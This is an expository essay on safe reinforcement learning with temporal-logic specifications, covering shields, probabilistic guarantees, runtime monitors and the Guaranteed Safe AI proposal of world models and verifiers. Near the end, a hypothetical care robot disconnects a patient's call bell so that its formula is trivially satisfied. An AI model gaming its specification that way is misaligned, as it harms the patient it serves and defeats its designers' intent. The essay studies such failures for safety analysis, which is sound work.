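Suppose a policy that hasn't yet failed has probability p of failing at each step. It survives n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10⁻⁶, the chance of failure is about 1% within 10,000 steps, 9.5% within 100,000, 63% within a million and 99.995% within ten million. Over an unlimited run, failure is certain for any fixed p above zero.

A learner that keeps improving can escape this only if its risk per step falls fast enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures total safety as the product of the survival chances at each step. If the chance of failure at step t is 1/(t + 1)², this product never falls below 1/2. If the chance of failure is 1/(t + 1), the product after T steps is 1/(T + 1), which tends to zero even though the risk per step also tends to zero.

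When a single failure is irrecoverable, a vanishing average risk is therefore not enough. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves that its method's total number of safety violations over T samples grows at most in proportion to √T. Like a √K bound on regret, this bound allows failures to continue forever.

### A finite service life

Real robots wear out. If the robot retires after N steps, the requirement becomes G≤N ¬water, which is finitary and therefore has a PAC guarantee. To survive its whole life with probability at least R, the robot needs (1 − p)ᴺ ≥ R, or

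p ≤ 1 − R^(1/N).

When R is close to 1, this limit is about (1 − R)/N, the permitted lifetime risk divided by the number of steps. The table gives the limit for a robot that makes one decision per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Service life | Steps | R = 90% | R = 99% | R = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 28,800 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One year | 7.2 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
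| Ten years | 72 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Learning to meet such a limit from samples alone takes a lot of data. In M₁ and M₂, the learner that follows the first exit it sees needs about ln(1/(2δ))/ε service lives of samples, regardless of how long a service life is. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is 161 service lives, or about 12 billion steps for the ten-year robot.

### Shielding

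A designer who knows what can happen in the environment can rule out failures before the robot takes its first step. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, attach a *shield* to the learner, a program that blocks dangerous actions both during training and afterwards. The designer computes it in advance:

1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton that enters an error state at the first violation.
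2. Write a model that lists the possible outcomes of each action. It needs no probabilities and can be coarse, but it must include everything that can really happen.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent picks their outcomes.
4. Start with all states except the error states. Remove every state in which each action has some possible outcome outside the remaining set, and repeat until nothing changes. The states that remain form the *winning region*, from which the agent can avoid failure forever.
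5. At each step, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the winning region.

In one example, the robot can move north, south, east or west on a grid of eight tiles. If it tries to move off the grid, it stays where it is.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | dock | dry | dry | flag |
| Bottom row | dry | ice | ice | water |

Moves always work on the dock, the flag and the dry tiles. On ice, any move may instead slide the robot one tile east. The first pass removes the ice in column 3, next to the water, because every action there may end in the water. The second pass removes the ice in column 2, because every action there may slide the robot to column 3. The third pass removes nothing, so the other five tiles are the winning region.

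The shield blocks *east* on the bottom-left tile and *south* in columns 2, 3 and 4 of the top row. It leaves 16 actions available, and the robot can learn the way to the flag by trial and error without risking falling into the water. In column 2, the shield has to act two tiles away from the water, because once the robot is on the ice it is too late.

Here, safety requires no samples because the possible transitions are already known. The shield would be the same whether the chance of sliding were one in two or one in a billion. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Using only the limits on the flow in and out, their method computes that the shield must forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The learner still has to learn how to save energy.

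### When the model omits a transition

Suppose wind pushes the robot from the top tile in column 3 onto the ice once in a million visits, whatever the robot does, and the model leaves this out. The shield still allows that tile, so a robot that patrols the top row forever will fall into the water with probability 1, although the problem may never have appeared in training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove safety only for environments that conform to the model, and their game counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent.

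But including the gust means every action in column 3 could end on the ice, so the tile drops out of the winning region and the shield blocks the only route to the flag. If the same were true of every tile, the winning region would be empty and no shield could guarantee safety forever.

### Shields that allow some risk

A probabilistic shield is meant to keep the chance of failure below a threshold rather than at zero. Limiting the risk of each step separately doesn't achieve this, because the risks accumulate. Three successive risks of 10% give a 27.1% chance of failure (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*).

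They also prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both guarantee safety and avoid interfering with any safe policy. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The robot drifts to the left or right bank with equal probability, and on either bank it can jump into the water or stay dry. A policy that jumps on only one of the banks is acceptable, but a policy that jumps on both always fails. The shield's decision can depend only on the bank where the robot has landed. If it allows the jump on both banks, it is unsafe, and if it forbids either jump, it interferes with an acceptable policy. At threshold zero, the original shield has both properties.

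*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) avoids the problem by requiring more information from the agent. The shield keeps a *violation budget*, and before each step the agent specifies how much risk to allow in each possible next state. With a budget of 0.5, it can assign 1 to the left bank and 0 to the right, because the average is 0.5. This gives the shield information about what the agent would have done on the other bank. Under the paper's assumptions, every policy that stays within the budget is safe, and the budget need not reduce the reward the agent can achieve.

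### Learning a shield from data

If the probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them from samples of each state–action pair in a simulator. They compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition and build a shield for the worst model within the intervals. The safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the intervals. The guarantee still requires either the graph or p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability.

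When only p_min is known, the list of observed outcomes counts as complete once the lower confidence limits on their probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min. For the eight-tile grid with p_min = 0.001 and 95% confidence overall, this takes about 9,230 samples of a move that always has the same outcome, but about 14 million of a move with two equally likely outcomes. The larger number is due to the test, because by the earlier calculation for p_min, 8,537 samples of each state-action pair are enough to see every transition with the same confidence.

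The experiments used from 10 to 20,000 samples per pair, at 95% confidence, in two versions of each of three environments. The robust shields met the required safety level in testing, while shields built from point estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. With too little data, the method sometimes could not produce a robust shield. The proof is better evidence of safety than these tests, which measured it on only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

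*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known graph and updates the shield while the agent learns, by default every 1,000 episodes. The shield normally allows an action if the estimated risk of failure over the next h steps can be kept to 5%. In two environments, a larger h reduced both failures and reward. In the first, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With h at 75 or less, the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes. With h at 100, it failed in 0.0%, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In the second, raising h from 6 to 200 reduced failures from 47.1% to 1.5% and reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

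The chance of failure over a whole episode can exceed the 5% limit. On an aircraft task, the final policy failed in about 8% of episodes, because the shield does not count risks already taken and allows the safest available actions when none meets the limit. During training, the agent also ignores the shield at 5% of its steps and picks a random action, because the shield might otherwise block a safe action forever for lack of data about it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the same problem, in which the shield restricts the exploration that supplies the data for its own model.

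### No failures, few failures, or failures only in simulation

An agent that must never fail and has no model of its environment can ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of questions tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it. However, both the rate of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor can tend to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if advice for one situation also works in similar ones. A 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn high reward in environments with irreversible mistakes.

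If a few failures are acceptable, the agent can find the dangerous actions itself. The learner in Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, tries state–action pairs at random. It crosses off a pair for good once the pair causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is already crossed off. On the eight-tile grid, it falls into the water exactly five times: once for each of the four actions on the ice in column 3, and once for moving south from the flag. It infers all the other dangers from these. The expected number of samples is at most

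(L + 1)·|S|·|A|·ln(|S|·|A| + 1)/p_min,

where L is the longest delay before damage can appear. With 28 pairs, L = 3 and p_min = 0.1, this is about 3,800. The learner must be able to try any pair directly, and without p_min it can't tell when it has found every danger.

For tasks of H steps, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, limit the expected total cost to a number b. If a failure costs 1 and ends the danger of further cost, b is the permitted failure probability. Learning a near-optimal policy that exceeds b by at most ε takes on the order of |S|·|A|·H³/ε² episodes. Learning one that doesn't exceed b at all takes

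|S|·|A|·H⁵/(ε²·ζ²),

where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below b. Both counts omit logarithmic factors. For the grid with H = 20, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, they are about 26 million and 4 trillion episodes. Since ζ can't exceed b, the second count grows without limit as the permitted failure probability approaches zero, so it gives no finite bound for "never". The promise of zero violation also applies only to the final policy, and the robot may fail while it learns.

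*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a guarantee for training. It bounds the violation of each policy during an initial estimation phase, and with high probability every later exploration policy satisfies the constraints. The bound on the length of the initial phase includes a term proportional to H⁴·|S|²·|A|.

Failures do little harm in a simulator, so in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) first train an agent on many simulated versions of a task, where it may violate constraints freely. This training produces good policies for the different versions and one policy that is safe in all of them. On the real task, the agent starts from the safe policy and moves towards better ones, and with high probability every policy it uses meets the constraint. The number of real samples grows with 1/ε² and with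 the variety of the tasks, not with the numbers of states and actions. A matching lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible. However, the constraint applies to an average over runs, so single runs can still fail. The guarantee also requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with a margin in every version of the task.

The result also depends on how well the simulated tasks cover the real one. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a safety policy first, then uses it to protect the agent during exploration. The remaining failures came mainly from regions where the safety policy had too little pretraining. If no simulated version of the grid includes the gust of wind, the robot will first encounter it on the real grid.

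## Do these limits count against temporal logic as a way to specify safe behaviour?

Temporal logic appeals to designers of safety-critical systems because a formula states exactly what a system must do, and a proof or a test can then establish that the system does it. The argument against using logic for learned behaviour is that the ability to establish this largely disappears. In an unknown environment, no learner has a PAC guarantee for a non-finitary formula such as "never enter the water".

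Knowledge of the environment can restore the guarantee, but designers are least likely to have that knowledge in the applications that most need it. When a robot works among people, for example, the most dangerous transitions may be so rare that nobody has observed them or can say how rare they are. This is why Yang and colleagues call the consequence of their theorem unacceptable for applications that need strong guarantees.

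All of this is correct, but it counts against logic only if another way of stating the task would do better.

### Would rewards be any safer?

Algorithms can have PAC guarantees for discounted reward, but the reward may not match the task. For the robot on the slippery grid, Yang varied the penalty for each step in the water from 0.2 to 10 and computed how often the reward-maximising policy reaches the flag without stepping in water. The success probability is highest for penalties between about 0.5 and 4, and close to zero at both ends of the range. The penalties that work best also shift when the discount factor changes from 0.8 to 0.9. R-MAX would meet its PAC guarantee for discounted reward at all of these penalties, including those at which the robot almost never completes the task.

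Average reward, which weights the distant future as heavily as the present, has no PAC guarantee either. Discounting makes an objective learnable by changing the goal, so a failure that comes late enough barely affects the return. A designer who wants the robot to stay dry forever therefore can't get that assurance from either rewards or logic.

A formula can still correctly state what the designer wants even if no amount of data can show that the system will satisfy it. "Never hit a pedestrian" remains the requirement for a car in either case. Writing down the full requirement also makes it easy to see how much of it the evidence covers. If the requirement is G ¬water and the guarantee is for G≤1000 ¬water, the guarantee clearly ends after 1,000 steps. A discount factor of 0.999 has the same limitation, but few people could tell that from the number.

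This defence is weaker for "eventually". Someone who asks a robot to fetch a parcel does not want it to arrive in a hundred years, but that would fully satisfy F delivered. Adding a deadline would make the formula learnable and bring it closer to the designer's intention. The defence also gives up half of logic's original appeal, because it uses the formula to state the goal and relies on something else for assurance that the goal will be met.

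### When the deployment ends but the harm does not

Real systems run for a limited time. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from logical formulas, remark that finitary formulas are often sufficient in practice. Yang and colleagues write two textbook tasks as formulas that are not finitary: balancing a pole on a moving cart is G up, and swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there is F G up. Even so, researchers usually train on both tasks in attempts of a few hundred steps.

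A bounded formula doesn't constrain anything that happens after its last step. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stack drums of chemicals and the formula covers its ten-year service life. A quick way of stacking that lets the drums fall in the eleventh year satisfies the formula. The designer can extend the horizon beyond the robot's retirement, but has to know how long the consequences last, and a longer horizon requires more samples.

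A risk that is acceptable for one robot may also be too high for a fleet. If each robot has a 1% chance of an accident during its service life, a fleet of 1,000 will have about ten accidents. For the chance of *any* accident in the fleet to be 1%, each robot's risk has to be about 0.001%. In the two-environment example, the learner that follows the first exit it sees would then need about 161,000 service lives of samples instead of 161. Even if the whole fleet shared its data, collecting those samples would take 161 generations of robots.

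Some tasks have no natural end. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of monitoring an area repeatedly. To make this objective finitary, the designer has to specify how often the robot must return and how long it must keep doing so, as in G≤100 F≤15 flag. Avoiding such numbers was one reason to use logic, but these are easier to choose than a penalty for stepping in water, because "at least every 15 steps" means the same thing on any floor, while the right penalty depends on how slippery the floor is.

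### How often do hard environments occur?

The impossibility proof needs only one pair of difficult environments for each formula, and real environments may be easier to learn in. Alur and colleagues observed that many existing techniques for learning from formulas work well in practice.

DiRL is one of the more successful methods. The same four researchers describe it in the 2025 tutorial and in a survey of the same name, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2026). DiRL uses the structure of the formula to divide a task into smaller ones. Suppose a warehouse robot has to visit room X or room E, then go to room C, and avoid obstacles throughout. There is no direct route from E to C. A typical reward scheme treats X and E as equally good, so a learner that happens to master the route to E may get stuck there.

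DiRL instead builds a graph with an edge for each subtask, such as "go from the start to X while avoiding obstacles". It learns a separate policy for each subtask it considers and estimates from simulated runs how often that policy succeeds. Suppose these estimates are 0.9 for reaching X and 0.9 for going from X to C, but 0.95 for reaching E and 0.1 for going on from there. The route through X then succeeds with probability 0.81 and the route through E with 0.095. DiRL finds the best route with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, using −log p as the length of an edge with success probability p, so that the shortest path has the largest product of probabilities. It trains each policy only when the search reaches its subtask, starting from the states in which the earlier policies leave the robot.

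On a simulated pick-and-place task with a robot arm, DiRL outperformed earlier methods with fewer than 400,000 samples. Logic can therefore make learning easier, although according to the survey it is likely to help little when the task is only to reach one place that is hard to get to.

DiRL does not guarantee an optimal policy, partly because it trains each policy to complete its own subtask, even if this leaves the robot badly placed for the next one. Yang's theorem does not rule out a guarantee, since DiRL's tasks have a fixed horizon. But the states are continuous, so sample bounds that depend on the number of states do not apply, and the researchers chose a scalable method instead of one they could prove optimal. Many learned controllers would lack guarantees for reasons like these even if every formula were PAC-learnable.

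Palasamudram and colleagues' learner found good policies long before its value bounds became tight. They suggest that the difference in value between the best policies and the rest is larger in practice than their worst-case formula allows. But benchmarks are poor evidence about rare hazards. If the decisive event in a benchmark happened once in a billion steps, no algorithm would make visible progress, so researchers have little reason to build or publish such a benchmark. Researchers can also recognise a good policy in a benchmark because they know the correct answer, which the designer of a real robot doesn't. M₁ and M₂ are a fair model of a hazard that has not yet appeared. Success on benchmarks is therefore good evidence that agents can learn tasks from formulas, but weak evidence that a particular agent will never do something rare and disastrous.

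### Logic without learning from scratch

Formulas have uses besides training. A planner that knows the environment's probabilities can compute an optimal policy directly. A shield can block dangerous actions while the agent runs, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this approach as a form of runtime enforcement. Alur and colleagues also point out that anyone can check a policy against a formula without knowing how the policy was produced. A high reward score shows only that the policy collects a lot of reward.

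These uses avoid the sample bounds for learning, but most of them still need information about the environment. The planner needs the full model, and the shield needs a complete list of possible outcomes. Checking a policy against G ¬water by simulation requires something like p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability, to decide when a run can stop. The methods that Jothimurugan and colleagues list for verifying neural-network policies include computing every state the system could reach, which also requires a model. The exception is testing a policy against a bounded formula, which requires only enough runs under the conditions in which the robot will work.

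Monitoring a running system has a similar limit. A monitor for G ¬water can raise an alarm when the robot enters the water, but by then the damage may be done, so it is more useful to monitor a warning sign, such as the robot stepping onto ice. A monitor for F flag can never report failure, because no finite run refutes the formula. A monitor is guaranteed to reach a verdict within a fixed number of steps only if the formula is finitary, so deadlines help the people supervising a system as well as the algorithm that trains it.

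### Proofs about a model of the world

Some AI safety researchers want to base much more capable systems on formal guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The specification can use temporal logic. For a self-driving car, they suggest a ranked set of rules, some of them temporal formulas, and a world model that includes the weather and the behaviour of other road users.

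The proof applies to the model, so the guarantee holds in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to include every possible effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. A shield depends on the same condition. The learnability question then becomes how to obtain a world model that leaves out nothing important.

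They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that experts have audited rank higher, followed by models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. The top level uses no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. No policy can keep a robot dry in every possible world, so this level suits only requirements that don't depend on the environment, such as limits on a program's own outputs.

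Where people cannot write the model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning a probability distribution over models from data. They explain that approximations of this distribution converge to the correct one as computation increases. But the correct distribution is conditional on the data, and more computation does not add observations. If the data contain no exit and M₁ and M₂ were equally plausible at the start, the correct distribution still gives each a probability of one half.

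For "never", the answer can depend almost entirely on what the model assumed before it saw any data. Suppose the robot has waited at its dock a million times without slipping. If the model initially treated every slip probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that the robot stays dry for the next n waits is

1,000,001/(1,000,001 + n).

After a million dry waits, the model's probability that the robot will stay dry is about 50% for another million waits, 9% for another ten million, and 0 for an unlimited run. If the model instead began with a 50% probability that slipping is impossible, the same million waits would raise the probability that the robot will stay dry forever to 99.9999%. Further dry waits cannot show which starting assumption was right.

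Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. In their simplest example, a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Without a fixed horizon, this bound falls to zero for any positive ε. For the robot with a ten-year service life, ε must be at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the bound at 99%. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 21 billion error-free steps, or 300 service lives.

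They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a planner needs accurate predictions only along the route it intends to take, while a safety proof has to cover every route that could lead to harm. Their stronger, more general answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. Engineers can then examine the assumptions, and a monitor can watch for violations while the system runs. In the driving example, such monitors trigger a backup system when the assumptions fail. This works if there is time to react. If the monitor first detects an unmodelled gust of wind when the robot is already sliding towards the water, the backup may be too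 late to stop it.

So the proposal doesn't avoid the limits on learning. Its definition of a guarantee includes proofs that a system will converge towards meeting its specification, although such proofs don't establish anything about the system at any particular date. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve the term "strong guarantees" for verifiers that do better, for example by proving an upper bound on the probability of failure. If the specification requires that something never happen, with no time limit, such a bound has to rest on knowledge that samples alone cannot supply, such as an engineer's proof that a valve cannot open.

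### Failing to learn the goal, or stating the wrong one

Yang argues that a safe and aligned AI system needs both a formal objective that captures what the user wants and a guarantee that the system will learn to achieve it. Yang makes exceptions for goals that are hard to formalise, such as writing humorous text, and for tasks where being better than the average person is good enough. Yang considers both requirements essential in driving, healthcare and finance.

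The distinction between the two requirements is sound, but a PAC guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It guarantees only that the learned policy is probably close to the best available one, which may itself be too dangerous to use. A policy that passes enough tests of a bounded formula may be safe enough even if a better one exists. Safety usually requires an absolute limit on the probability of failure, so the exception for "good enough" performance may cover some high-stakes cases too.

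No learning guarantee protects against a badly chosen formula. Suppose a care robot must come whenever a patient rings a bell, which the designer writes as G (bell → F arrive). A robot that disconnects the bell satisfies this formula in every run, because the bell never rings. Disconnecting the bell is therefore an optimal policy. It would pass any statistical test of the formula, and more training data would help the learner find it. If the robot instead leaves the bell connected but sometimes fails to arrive because it has learned a poor route, more data or better knowledge of the building can help.

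The labels can also be wrong. If the robot's camera doesn't recognise shallow puddles, a policy can satisfy G ¬water according to the labels even though the robot gets wet. The 2026 survey *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* lists raw sensor data and incomplete observations as open problems, and names the need for an appropriate specification as a main caveat of the approach. Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary with the same title, also finds that coarse or incomplete formulas often limit the approach's practical value.

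Better learning can make these mistakes worse. A strong learner would probably discover that it can disconnect the bell, which a weak one might never do. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once something optimises for it, and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system pursuing it is good at planning. Such accuracy is hard to achieve for a concept like "harm", which has no agreed formal definition. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the person who receives it.

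Rewards and written instructions can be wrong in the same ways as formulas, but logic makes some errors easier to find before training begins. Software can check whether any run satisfies a formula, which would expose a contradiction such as G p ∧ F ¬p. It can also search for a run on which two candidate formulas disagree, and the designer can then decide which formula classifies that run correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to produce such examples. For the care robot, a run in which the robot unplugs the bell satisfies the original formula but violates the one that adds the requirement G connected. The search can find this run only after a person or program has proposed the second formula.
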